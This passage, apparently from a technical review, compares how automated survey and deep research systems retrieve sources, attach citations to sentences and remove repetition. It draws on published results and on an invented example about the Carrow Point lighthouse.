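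For comparison, a plain retrieval system received the same number of papers and, without an outline, kept adding text until the survey was long enough. Both systems used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Wang and colleagues tested them on 20 topics and also scored surveys written by people.

| Length (tokens) | Plain retrieval: recall / precision (%) | AutoSurvey: recall / precision (%) | Human surveys: recall / precision (%) |
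|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 78.14 / 71.92 | 82.48 / 77.42 | 80.00 / 87.50 |
| 16,000 | 71.48 / 65.31 | 81.34 / 76.94 | 88.52 / 79.63 |
| 32,000 | 79.88 / 65.03 | 83.14 / 78.04 | 88.57 / 77.14 |
| 64,000 | 68.79 / 61.97 | 82.25 / 77.41 | 86.33 / 77.78 |

AutoSurvey's scores hardly change with length, while plain retrieval is about ten points worse in both recall and precision at 64,000 tokens than at 8,000. Retrieving sources separately for each subsection may explain this stability, although the outline and a later revision step may also have helped. Without retrieval, AutoSurvey's recall was 60.11% and its precision 51.65%. The human surveys don't reach 100% either, so some of the shortfall probably reflects how scholars cite and how strict the judge models were.

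Wang and colleagues also examined 100 unsupported claims. In 39% of them, the cited paper was the wrong one for the claim. One citation for the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, pointed to a paper that only mentions the law. Such a paper could easily score well on similarity. In another 51%, the claim was broader than the source's conclusion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on its memory, so better retrieval might not prevent it.

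IterSurvey, from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow*, changes three things about how AutoSurvey finds and uses papers:

- It searches in rounds. After reading a batch of papers, the model updates the outline and proposes new search terms for what is missing.
- It replaces each abstract with a *paper card*, a summary of the paper's contributions, methods and findings.
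- When the outline is complete, it links every paper it has consulted to the relevant sections. The model writes each subsection from these papers and up to 60 more from a new search.

When both systems used GPT-4o mini to write, IterSurvey had a recall of 70% and AutoSurvey had 64%. Both had a precision of 64%. Zhang and colleagues also tested IterSurvey on five topics, adding its parts one at a time. Searching in rounds improved coverage and organization, but recall fell from 67% to 59%. Adding the cards raised recall to 71%, and a final round of review and revision raised it to 77%. With so few topics, the drop may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that recall improved because the model had better summaries of its sources, and they give no sign that the extra searching improved recall.

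*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further in choosing sources before writing. It starts from a few relevant papers and collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. It filters these using embeddings, and a language model reranks those that remain. The system then takes notes on each paper's full text, groups the papers by theme, and assigns them to sections. When the model writes a subsection, it receives only the notes on the papers assigned to that subsection and an analysis of how those papers relate.

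| System | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| SurveyForge, the best earlier system tested | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| DeepSurvey | 63.0 | 56.9 |
| DeepSurvey with a simpler search | 44.7 | 40.6 |
| DeepSurvey with abstracts instead of full-text notes | 60.0 | 52.9 |

Replacing the citation-based search reduced both scores more than removing any other part of the system. However, the replacement searched a fixed database instead of the much broader Semantic Scholar index, so the drop reflects both the change in search method and the change in collection.

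AutoSurvey's recall was 82% in its original test, 64% in the IterSurvey comparison and 44% in the DeepSurvey comparison. The writing models and judge models differed each time. The first two tests used the same 20 topics, but the DeepSurvey test used a different set that included topics outside computer science. It also used one model, MiMo-V2.5, to write all the surveys and judge their citations. The differences between systems within each test are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

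### Fetching sources by identifier

If a model has already read a source while planning a section, there is little reason to search for it again by similarity. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records the sources chosen for each section in the outline.

WebWeaver has a planner and a writer. When the planner searches the web, a language model uses titles and snippets to pick promising results and opens those pages. It writes a short summary of each page for the planner and extracts detailed evidence, such as quotations and figures. The evidence goes into a memory bank, where each item has an identifier. The planner alternates between searching and revising the outline, where it lists the identifiers of the evidence for each section.

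The writer takes the sections in order. For each one, it fetches the listed items, plans the text, and writes it. The system then replaces those items in the writer's context window with a short placeholder before the next section begins.

In the lighthouse example, the planner could list the 1928 minutes under the section on electric light despite their low similarity to the heading. But the planner works from summaries, so it may miss the minutes if their summary leaves out the date. The writer receives only the evidence listed in the outline. The initial web search can also miss a source, as in any other system.

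Li and colleagues report that WebWeaver had the highest citation accuracy of the systems they compared on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. Those systems differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from using identifiers.

### Do large context windows make selection unnecessary?

Long context windows can't replace the first search. At 1,500 tokens per paper, AutoSurvey's collection would be about 800 million tokens, far more than any model can take in. A reference pool is much smaller. WebWeaver often gathers more than 100,000 tokens, which would fit in the 200,000-token window that Claude 3 Haiku had in 2024. The 60 papers AutoSurvey uses for a single subsection can take up 90,000 tokens.

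Giving the model the whole pool would prevent the error in the lighthouse example, because nothing would be dropped. It would also let the model detect conflicts between sources. Li and colleagues argue against it, saying that models miss details in long inputs and that material meant for one section influences another. Yang and colleagues also limit the context for each subsection, citing *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025).

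Experiments from 2026 support giving the model only some of the retrieved material. When Ye and colleagues removed Deep-Reporter's filter, the model had about twice as much material to choose from, and the share of its cited text passages that matched the approved evidence fell from 48.7% to 43.3%. In CA-RAG's tests on financial agreements, plain retrieval produced documents that met noticeably fewer requirements with nine passages per section than with six.

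Both experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026. They varied only the number of search results the model received, and never gave it the entire pool. A stronger model may be less distracted by extra passages, which would be a reason to include more of them, since every filter removes some useful ones.

A model that writes each section from selected sources also lacks the material behind the other sections. Deep-Reporter compensates by giving it a running summary of the report and the end of the previous section. When Ye and colleagues withheld this context from a version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task, the score for the whole report, which covers coherence and repetition, fell from 32.3 to 19.8.

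## How is a citation attached to a sentence?

Once a model has the sources for a section, the system has to connect each sentence to the right ones. The model can write source numbers as it goes, or a later step can match citations to the finished sentences. The system can also choose the evidence first and have the model write each sentence from it. In some systems, an ordinary program inserts the facts and the model writes only the prose around them.

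Suppose the section on electric light at Carrow Point has two sources, both invented:

1. Harbour board minutes, May 1928: "Generator now running at Carrow Point, paraffin deliveries to stop."
2. Pilots' handbook, 1930: "Carrow Point light, visible 18 miles, formerly 14."

A good sentence would be "Carrow Point changed to electric light in 1928, and by 1930 its light was visible at 18 miles instead of 14 (1)(2)." It needs both sources, because the minutes don't give the range and the handbook doesn't mention electricity. Neither source says the new lamp caused the longer range.

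### Citing while writing

In the simplest method, a program numbers the sources, puts them in the model's context window, and tells the model to add the number of the supporting source after each statement. The model writes the text and the numbers together, and the program turns the numbers into references. Gao and colleagues' 2023 experiments and STORM both use this method.

The model predicts a source number just as it predicts any other word. A program can confirm that source 2 exists, but this method doesn't ensure that source 2 contains the statement it is cited for. For the lighthouse, the model might write "Electric light reached Carrow Point in 1928 and extended its range to 18 miles (1)." That sentence doesn't cite the handbook, and neither source says that electric light extended the range.

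How often such errors occur depends heavily on the task. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with an early version of Google's Gemini. When the model summarized several documents, 3.4% of its sentences lacked a citation, and a judge model rated 88.7% as supported. When it wrote long answers to questions, 26.9% lacked a citation, and the judge rated 49.8% as supported.

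Recent systems still cite while writing, but often with identifiers instead of simple numbers. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), the model includes the identifiers of its evidence notes in the text of each chapter, and a separate tool assembles the report. The model reruns this tool after a small edit. Identifiers that stay the same throughout a project prevent mix-ups when source 3 in one chapter would be source 7 in another, but the model can still choose the wrong note.

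The same system's instructions forbid the model to fill in missing dates, figures or definitions from common sense. If evidence is missing, the model may look again at the candidate sources or state in the report that the evidence is insufficient. These rules are sensible, but the model may not follow them. Hirsch and colleagues found that in systems with several models, both content and citations can also get corrupted as one model passes text to the next.

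### Matching citations to finished sentences

MOG, the Wikipedia system from Yu and colleagues, writes each section from short factual statements without citing them, and adds the citations in three further steps:

1. A program splits the finished text into sentences.
2. A language model pairs each sentence with the most relevant stored statements.
3. The system follows those statements back to the web pages they came from and cites the pages.

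The writing model therefore only has to write the text, and the matching model handles one sentence at a time. For the lighthouse sentence, the matching model should find one stored statement about the generator and another about the range, and cite both sources.

But a matching step selects the closest evidence, and there is nearly always something close. If the writing model had put the change in 1926, the minutes would still be the best match, and the wrong date would be cited to a document that contradicts it. Retrieval by similarity can fail in a comparable way, by ranking a passage highly because it is on the right subject even though it doesn't contain the fact.

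Yu and colleagues' results show signs of this. They measured the *citation rate*, the share of sentences with at least one citation, on well-documented topics and on topics with less material online. On the less documented topics, the rate fell from 90.65% to 86.09% for STORM. It rose from 94.84% to 95.91% for MOG and from 92.92% to 93.55% for the simpler baseline, both of which add citations after the text is written. Yu and colleagues take this as an advantage of separating citation from writing.

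A higher citation rate does not necessarily mean better support, though. Between the same two sets of topics, the baseline attached citations to slightly more of its sentences, but fewer of those sentences had support, and its citation recall fell by almost ten points. STORM's recall fell by about as much, but nearly half of that drop could come from an increase in sentences without citations, where readers can at least see that something is missing.

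The baseline and STORM write their sections in much the same way, so they allow a rough comparison between citing while writing and matching citations to the text afterwards. On well-documented topics, matching afterwards gave about five points more recall and about five points less precision, as expected from a step that adds citations generously. The two systems' research steps also differed, so the citation method may not explain the whole difference.

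The choice of judge may also have favored MOG. GPT-4o mini judged the citations in these tests, and it had also chosen MOG's citations. If it misread a source when choosing a citation, it could easily misread it again when judging. In STORM, the writing model chose the citations, and it was a different model from the judge.

Storing short statements instead of passages helped MOG use more of its research. It cited 49 of the 65 web pages it collected for an average well-documented topic, while the baseline cited 23 of 77. However, a short statement can lose its place in a sequence of events. Yu and colleagues give the example of an account of a sports match, where the order matters.

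### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues reversed the order. In their method, the evidence for a sentence exists before the sentence does, and it becomes the citation automatically:

1. *Content selection.* The model copies relevant stretches of text, called *spans*, from the sources. A program searches for each span in the source documents and discards any that it can't find word for word.
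2. *Sentence planning.* The model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one group for each future sentence.
3. *Sentence generation.* The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group of spans and the sentences already written.

In the third step, the model chooses a sentence s(i+1) that is probable given what it has to work from:

p( s(i+1) | s(1), …, s(i), C(i+1) )

where C(i+1) is the group of spans for the new sentence. The earlier sentences are there for coherence. The spans in C(i+1) then serve as the citation.

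For the lighthouse, the model might select "Generator now running at Carrow Point, paraffin deliveries to stop" from the minutes and "visible 18 miles, formerly 14" from the handbook. It would then group the two passages and write the sentence from them, so its sources would not have to be inferred later.

This can go wrong with the date, which appears at the top of the minutes, outside the selected span. In this method the model still sees the surrounding document, with the selected spans marked, so it can take "1928" from the unmarked text. The sentence would be correct and the document would support it, but the cited span would not. If the model saw only the spans, it would have to omit the date or supply it from memory.

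Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with having the model add citations as it writes. They also tried a variant in which the model plans and writes the sentences in a single step. All three approaches used Gemini.

| Task and method | Sentences supported (%) | Cited text per sentence (tokens) | Sentences without a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, citing while writing | 88.7 | 843.6 | 3.4 |
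| Summaries, evidence first | 79.5 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| Summaries, evidence first, one-step variant | 72.8 | 75.3 | 1.5 |
| Long answers, citing while writing | 49.8 | 2,153.3 | 26.9 |
| Long answers, evidence first | 78.7 | 65.2 | 0.0 |
| Long answers, evidence first, one-step variant | 89.3 | 48.2 | 0.0 |

Selecting evidence first worked much better for long answers but worse for summaries. Part of the gain on answers probably comes from avoiding missing citations, since this method gives every sentence a group of spans from the start. The drop on summaries is harder to interpret, because a whole document is more likely than a short span to contain what a sentence needs. A more exact citation can therefore leave a sentence unsupported even if the sentence is no less accurate.

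The writing also got somewhat worse. On summaries, word overlap with the human version fell from 19.0, when Gemini wrote without citations, to 16.7 with the three-step method. The one-step variant scored 19.5 but had the lowest support of the three. On long answers, the one-step variant was best on every measure in the table and also had the most word overlap, so no version of the method was best for both tasks.

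### From spans to claims

Slobodkin and colleagues ran their tests on summaries and answers, which are much shorter than reports. Writing a report also requires deciding which evidence belongs in which section. *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph linking claims to evidence and records in it which evidence each section may use. The model then writes the report from that graph.

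ClaimWriter, from August 2026, has a similar design. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) describes how the system extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline derived from the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources. For Carrow Point, the draft would start from two claims, one about the change to electric light, linked to the minutes, and one about the range, linked to the handbook.

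Wu tested ClaimWriter by putting it into three existing deep research systems and replacing only the part that writes the report. The searching stayed the same, so any difference must come from the writing, which makes this a better experiment than most comparisons between whole systems. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. Recall of necessary facts, the share of the facts a report needs that appear in it, rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed largely the same.

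These are ratios, so their practical effect depends on the starting point. If 10% of claims had been hallucinations before, 2.2% to 3.8% would be afterwards. If a report had contained 50% of the necessary facts, it would now contain 60% to 85%. The improvement in both measures matters because a writer can easily reduce hallucination by saying less.

The measurements come from ClaimProbe, an audit that Wu introduced together with the writer. It splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the system retrieved. It measures four things, which the lighthouse can illustrate:

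- *Hallucination*: the report names the keeper, but no retrieved source does.
- *Misattribution*: the report gives the range as 18 miles and cites the minutes, although the figure comes from the handbook.
- *Citation hygiene*: whether the citations themselves are in order.
- *Necessary-fact recall*: the report describes the electric lamp at length and never says when it arrived.

Citation recall would not detect omissions. A report of one supported sentence has a citation recall of 100%, however much it leaves out.

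Evaluators usually grade deep research reports with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge applies to the report as a whole. Wu found that strong systems can leave out key evidence and attribute claims to the wrong sources while their rubric scores remain stable. This makes sense if the rubric measures thoroughness and organization, since moving a citation from the handbook to the minutes affects neither.

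ClaimProbe may favor ClaimWriter somewhat, because ClaimWriter builds reports from claims linked to sources, the same unit that ClaimProbe counts. But the systems' original writers had access to the same evidence, so this advantage is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. ClaimWriter can also make errors when it extracts claims. If it extracted "visible 13 miles" from the handbook, the draft would state the wrong range with a link to the right page.

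Links between claims and sources also make a report easier to update, because when a source changes, the system can revise only the claims that depend on it. If a new edition of the handbook corrected the range to 17 miles, for example, only the second Carrow Point claim would need revision. In Wu's tests, ClaimWriter carried changed facts into the revised reports more often than any other update method, and was more cost-effective.

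### Letting a program insert the facts

A model that starts from the right claim can still change it when writing the sentence. It can round a figure, turn an increase into a decrease, or present a tentative finding as established. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced *claim-locked reporting*, which takes decisions about rounding, direction and certainty away from the model. The method is designed for reports on statistical results from an earlier analysis.

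A program turns a structured record of the results into a list of claims. Each claim has a pointer to its evidence, along with its numbers, its direction (such as an increase) and the strongest wording the evidence allows. The program creates a claim only if it can find evidence for every required part. Further rules check for known risks, such as confusing a correlation with an independent effect. These rules can forbid a claim or weaken its permitted wording, but never strengthen it. The program then prints the numbers, tables and directions, and the model writes short connecting paragraphs.

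The list for Carrow Point might look like this:

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Change to electric light | Range of the light |
| Source | Minutes | Handbook |
| Numbers | 1928 | 14 and 18 miles |
| Direction | none | Increase |
| Wording allowed | Plain statement | Plain statement, no cause |

The program would print something like "Electric light: 1928 (1). Visible range: 18 miles, formerly 14 (2)." The model might introduce this with "The light changed considerably in these years." The result reads less smoothly than the sentence at the start of this section, but the model doesn't have to write the numbers itself.

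Fan, Li and colleagues give a real example from a brain-scan study that compared how closely activity in pairs of brain regions was connected in obese people and in people of normal weight. The groups differed in 10,041 connections. Only 8 of these differences remained after the analysis adjusted for body mass index, which isn't surprising, because body mass index had defined the groups. A report could state the figure of 10,041 correctly, cite the right analysis, and still mislead by calling the differences an independent effect of obesity. The claim-locked version ties the two figures together and forbids that phrase.

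They compared the method with several others, using Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the writing models. One comparison is especially useful. In the *hybrid template*, a program also prints the numbers, but the model chooses which numbers to put in the slots. The main measure was whether repeated runs on the same results produced the same numbers. If A and B are the sets of numbers in two reports, their overlap is

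J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two reports contain four numbers each and share three of them, their overlap is 3/5, or 60%. The table also gives the results of a blinded check in which reviewers looked through 120 clinical trial reports per method for any that reversed the direction of the finding.

| Method | Overlap, brain scan reports (%) | Overlap, clinical trial reports (%) | Trial reports with the direction reversed |
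|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3 | 74.7 | 14 |
| Fixed output format | 22.0 | 90.0 | 13 |
| Citing blocks of evidence | 24.1 | 73.2 | 6 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1 | 79.5 | 17 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0 |

The high overlap is partly by design, since a program that prints from a fixed list prints the same thing each time. As Fan, Li and colleagues say, the 37.4-point gap over the hybrid template on brain scans is more informative, although with only 20 reports per method, its 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1 to 59.7 points. On clinical trials, the gap over the template was 20.5 points, but a fixed output format without any inserted numbers already reached 90%. These reports were short and contained few numbers, so the models had less room to vary.

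The reversed findings matter more to a reader. All the methods received the same record of each trial, yet most reversed about one finding in ten. Asking the model to cite blocks of evidence roughly halved the reversals compared with free writing. The hybrid template did worst, which shows that neat text printed by a program can still contain a wrong choice. The test included only trials with a significant increase or decrease, so it doesn't show how the methods handle a finding of no difference.

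Automatic checks can miss such reversals. FActScore, which breaks a text into small facts and checks each against the source, gave a perfect score to a freely written report that reversed a trial's result, because the report reused numbers from the source. It gave zero to a claim-locked report that correctly described an increase from 2.77 to 5.76, because the wording didn't match. Overall, FActScore ranked claim-locked reporting last of the seven methods tested.

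With DeepSeek as the writer, the method also used fewer input tokens per brain scan report than free writing (about 12,500 compared with 20,600) and took less time (77 seconds compared with 112). It did not fully control the connecting prose, however. The brain scan reports still contained an average of 0.75 sentences with strong wording and no hedge, compared with 2.95 for free writing.

The main drawback is that errors in the record are copied into the report. If someone had entered the lighthouse's new range as 13 miles, the program would print a decrease from 14 to 13 in every run. The method also requires a structured record. A clinical trial produces a table of results, but most of the material for a survey or an encyclopedia article is prose, so a model would first have to extract the facts and could make mistakes. Claim-locked reporting therefore suits the parts of a long document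 that present figures from structured data better than a section on a musician's style.

### How much text a citation points to

A citation can point to a whole document, a passage, a sentence or an exact span. The choice matters a great deal to the person checking the text, though it barely changes how the page looks. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the main effort in checking a machine-written report is tracing which passage supports which sentence. They propose measuring directly the effort an audit takes, along with how much of a report has traceable sources, whether those links are sound, and whether the report shows where its sources conflict.

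In Slobodkin and colleagues' test of long answers, citing whole documents left an average of 2,153 tokens (roughly 1,600 words) of cited text to check per sentence, though a reader could skim or search it. Citing only spans of those documents reduced this to 65 tokens (about 50 words), and people checked the text in less than half the time.

LongCite has models cite individual sentences of a long document. A cited sentence is easier to find than a fact somewhere in a fifty-page report, and it usually carries more context than a fragment does. MOG instead cites a short statement that a model extracted from the page. The statement is quick to read, but it is machine-written, and a reader who compares the article only with the statement will not notice if the extraction was wrong, so the citation still needs a link to the original page.

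Short spans can also mislead by leaving out a nearby qualification. If the handbook's next sentence said that the range of 18 miles applied only in exceptionally clear weather, the span "visible 18 miles, formerly 14" would still seem to support the article fully, but someone who opened the page would see the qualification. The most useful citation probably gives the exact words and a way to see them in context, so that readers can check the claim quickly, or thoroughly with little more effort.

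### Training models to cite

All these methods can work with an ordinary model and instructions, but developers can also train a model for the task. Slobodkin and colleagues trained PRIMERA, a small model with 447 million parameters, on examples showing which source spans belonged to which sentence. While the model selected evidence, the software restricted it to text that occurred in the sources, so it could not invent a quotation.

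The trained model gave the shortest citations in the study, at 33 tokens per sentence for summaries and 21 for long answers. But the judge model rated only 64.4% of its summary sentences and 52.7% of its answer sentences as supported, compared with 79.5% and 78.7% for Gemini with instructions alone. Gemini was a far more capable model, so this is not a fair test of training against instructions. The results do show that exact quotation doesn't guarantee support, because every span was copied word for word from a source and over a third of the summary sentences still went beyond the text of their spans.

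More recent training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and receives a reward for good attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it with a lucky guess or a shortcut, and citations don't affect the reward. Trainers can instead break a complex question into smaller facts and reward the model for each fact it identifies and supports with a correct citation, as long as the facts together lead to the answer. If the question were which lighthouse on a given coast was the first whose light reached 18 miles, the model would have to name the right lighthouse and cite a source for each light's range.

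Such a reward is only as reliable as the judge that decides whether a citation is correct. If the judge accepted any page on the right subject, the model would learn to cite such pages even when they don't support the sentence, which is the same error that occurs when citations are matched by similarity.

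## What happens to citations when repeated material is cut?

A system that writes a report section by section usually repeats itself. Cutting the repetition makes the report easier to read, but each repeated sentence may have its own citation, so the system also has to choose which citations to keep. A wrong choice can leave a sentence with a source that supports only part of it.

### Why sections repeat each other

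Many systems write each section without access to the others, so the model can't tell what they already cover. The sections also draw on overlapping sources. In a report on the fictional lighthouse at Carrow Point, minutes from 1928 about the new generator could match the headings "The lamp", "The keepers" and "Modernization". A system that searches the sources separately for each heading could give the minutes to all three sections, and each might then describe the change to electric light.

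Many systems split documents into passages that share some text with their neighbours, so that a sentence near a boundary keeps its context. Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026) point out in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* that a search can then return several nearly identical passages, which take up space that other evidence could have filled.

Deep research systems often reuse the same material in several sections with slightly different wording or framing, which lengthens the report without adding much. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this repetition to heavy reliance on a few sources.

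### Measuring repetition

A judge model that reads a whole report often misses this kind of repetition. Fan, Niu and colleagues therefore have the judge compare two paragraphs at a time and score each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no redundancy. The report's score is the average over its pairs. A report with n paragraphs has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, since each paragraph pairs with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ten paragraphs make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work, so they scored at most 30 pairs per report. They also left out the first and last paragraphs, where some repetition is acceptable.

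The table shows the averages for 100 reports from each of four commercial systems, with GPT-4o as the judge. The reports date from August and early September 2025, and the products have changed since.

| System | Average length (tokens) | Redundancy score (4 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The longest reports had the most repetition and the shortest had the least, but four systems are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences. The judge's scores differed from those of human experts by 0.31 on average, even on the reports used to tune its instructions, so the gap between OpenAI and Qwen is not evidence of a real difference.

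All four scores look high, but an average over pairs can be high even when much of the text is repeated. If every paragraph in a 40-paragraph report had one exact duplicate, half the report would be redundant, yet only 20 of the 780 pairs would be duplicates. If those pairs scored 0 and the rest scored 4, the average would be 3.90, higher than any system's score in the table. A random sample of 30 pairs would contain fewer than one duplicate pair on average.

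*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sections. The Nomad system explores a collection of documents, looks for insights without waiting for a question, and writes a cited report on each. Its *distinctness* measure leaves out summaries, conclusions and very short sections. A report with eight remaining sections has only 28 pairs, so the judge can read them all. For longer reports, it reads a random sample of 30. Jia and colleagues also count the pairs that score 0 or 1 and list the worst ones, which is more useful to an editor than the average.

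They compared Nomad with GPT Researcher and OpenAI's o3-deep-research on health and development reports and on research papers about AI agents. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less repetition.

| Task | GPT Researcher | o3-deep-research | Nomad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and development, supplied documents | 71.9 | 73.0 | 61.1 |
| Health and development, web search | 75.4 | 71.3 | 56.7 |
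| AI agents, supplied documents | 85.8 | 69.9 | 63.6 |
| AI agents, web search | 85.7 | 70.5 | 57.2 |

Nomad repeated itself most on all four tasks, even though it writes its sections in order and gives the model all the earlier text, so writing sections independently can't be the only cause of repetition. Each Nomad report develops a single insight, and its outline states how every section advances the same argument, which may encourage the model to restate it. When Jia and colleagues replaced o3 with the stronger GPT-5 for the exploration, overall quality rose on all four tasks, but distinctness fell by 3.5 to 6.6 points.

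### Filtering and choosing passages

Repetition can first be reduced before the search, by removing duplicate passages from the collection. Berdyugina and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Removing exact or nearly exact copies barely shrank the collection. Removing passages with similar embeddings saved more space, but aggressive settings also removed useful information. The best compromise was to treat two passages as duplicates if they contained exactly the same set of named entities, such as people, places and dates. This removed about 27% to 36% of the passages, depending on how they split the documents, and the search results stayed close to those from the full collection.

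They tested only the search, not any text written from its results, so the effect on citations is unknown. The rule could remove evidence that a report needs. "Generator running at Carrow Point, May 1928" and "Keeper dismissed at Carrow Point, May 1928" contain the same place and date but describe different events.

A system can also avoid duplicates when it chooses passages for a section. *Maximal marginal relevance*, a method that Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, chooses passages one at a time and penalizes each candidate for resembling those already chosen. The score of a passage p is

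λ cos(p, q) − (1 − λ) max cos(p, s)

where q is the section heading, s stands for any passage already chosen, and cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The system subtracts only the highest similarity to a chosen passage. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much relevance counts compared with novelty. At λ = 1, the method is the same as an ordinary similarity search.

In the earlier lighthouse example, a similarity search chose A, a general remark about the coast's lighthouses, and B, and so missed C, the only passage with the date. With λ at 0.5, maximal marginal relevance also begins with A, but its second choice is different:

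| Passage | Similarity to the heading | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Museum display | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| C. Minutes of 1928 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.08 |

The section now receives the date. The result depends on the setting, though, and with λ at 0.7 the system would choose B again.

The penalty also applies to passages that a careful writer would want. A second source resembles the first whether it confirms the date or gives a different one. If both kinds are left out, the report loses a citation that supports the date, and the reader doesn't learn that sources disagree about it.

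*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles. The system groups documents on the same factual point, then chooses sentences from each group. It first reserves the sentence from each source that is most similar to the claim under review, so that no source is lost at this step. That sentence may not contain the evidence, however.

### Merging claims before writing

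Instead of discarding repeated evidence, a system can merge it and keep all the sources. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, does this in CAMS, a system that summarizes several documents on one topic:

1. A language model extracts short claims from each document, with an exact quotation for each. A program finds the quotation in the document and records its position.
2. The system groups claims with similar embeddings.
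3. A second model checks whether the claims in a group entail each other in both directions.
4. Each group keeps the quotations of all its members as its sources.
5. The system selects groups by their importance and support, with a penalty for resembling groups already selected.
6. The writing model ends each sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used, and a program turns these into citations.

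The third step is necessary because "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings but contradict each other. When two claims conflict, CAMS links them so that the summary can report both. With this check, 90% of the pairs of claims that the system grouped together were equivalent, compared with 71% without it. About one pair in ten was still wrongly merged, which gives a sentence a citation to a source that says something slightly different.

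Guan tested the citations on 450 statements from news summaries, each supported by at least two documents. CAMS raised the recall of the supporting passages from 38% to 64% without inflating the number of cited sources, and Guan attributes the gain to grouping claims across documents. News summaries are much shorter than reports, but the method would also suit a reference pool in which many pages repeat the same facts.

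*TRACE* (2026) applies a similar method to claims drawn from several videos. A language model checks that the claims in a group state the same proposition. The system then keeps the most complete claim and attaches all the group's citations to it. According to *TRACE*, this improves citation recall and avoids the loss of precision that occurs when a model freely rewrites the claims into one.

Keeping the most complete claim can still leave it with a citation that supports only part of it. If one source dates the generator to May 1928 and another only to 1928, the merged claim would give the month and cite both. The second source doesn't support the month, so its citation would lower citation precision. A strict equivalence check should prevent this merge, but it would leave more repetition in the text.

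Other systems, such as MOG, avoid repetition in the plan by giving each factual statement to only one section.

### Writing in sequence

A system can also show the model what it has already written. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the sections of an illustrated report in order. For each new section, the model receives research notes and the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the earlier sections. This takes much less space than the full text, but a summary may leave out a detail that the next section then repeats.

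Ma and colleagues tested their system without its research notes, image search and chart generator, but never without the summaries, so their results don't show how much the summaries help. Deep-Reporter provides better evidence, because its score for coherence and repetition fell sharply without similar context. Nomad's results show that a model can still repeat earlier text when it has access to it.

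When sections are written in sequence, a later section may repeat a fact cited earlier without repeating the citation, as a human writer often would. The scoring in *Nomad* partly allows for this by giving half credit to a figure with no supporting citation if the same figure appears in an earlier section. But if an editing step deletes the earlier mention and keeps the repetition, the citation is lost too.

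### Cutting the finished draft

The remaining repetition has to be cut from the draft itself, for example with a deletion prompt like STORM's. To remove one sentence this way, the model may have to reproduce thousands of words that should stay the same, along with their citation markers.

Merging two sentences is harder than deleting one. Here are two sentences from different sections of the lighthouse report, each with its own invented source:

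> The storm of 1903 put the light out for nine days (5).
>
> The storm of 1903 flooded the keeper's cottage (9).

Source 5 is an engineer's report on the lamp, and source 9 is a newspaper article about the flood. Neither source mentions the other's subject. A model asked to remove the repetition might produce:

> The storm of 1903 put the light out for nine days and flooded the keeper's cottage (5).

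The new sentence is true and reads well, but its citation supports only half of it. A reader who opens the engineer's report will find the right storm and the nine days, and may not notice that the report doesn't mention the flood. The next table gives the standard measures, citation recall and precision, for this result and two alternatives.

| Version | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sentences | 2 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |
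| Merged sentence citing (5) | 0 out of 1 | 0 out of 1 |
| Merged sentence citing (5) and (9) | 1 out of 1 | 2 out of 2 |
| Only the flood kept, citing (5) and (9) | 1 out of 1 | 1 out of 2 |

A sentence merged from two others needs both citations, but if the model drops one of the facts, it should drop that fact's citation too. A few such mistakes can noticeably lower a report's score. If 85 of a report's 100 sentences are supported, merging ten pairs of supported sentences into ten unsupported ones leaves 65 supported sentences out of 90. Recall falls from 85% to 72%, although the report contains no new information.

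Checking the merged sentence as a whole would reveal a problem. CAMS also splits each finished sentence into small facts and checks each one against the cited text, which in this example should identify the flood as the unsupported part. A system that keeps links between claims and sources, as ClaimWriter does, could also restore the missing citation without another search.

After the text is final, the system still has to merge the reference lists. TVIR numbers the references in each section from 1, so the numbers clash when the sections are joined. It first removes each section's uncited references. It then merges duplicates with the same web address or content, renumbers the remaining references, and updates the markers in the text. Systems that use permanent identifiers while writing need to assign numbers only once.

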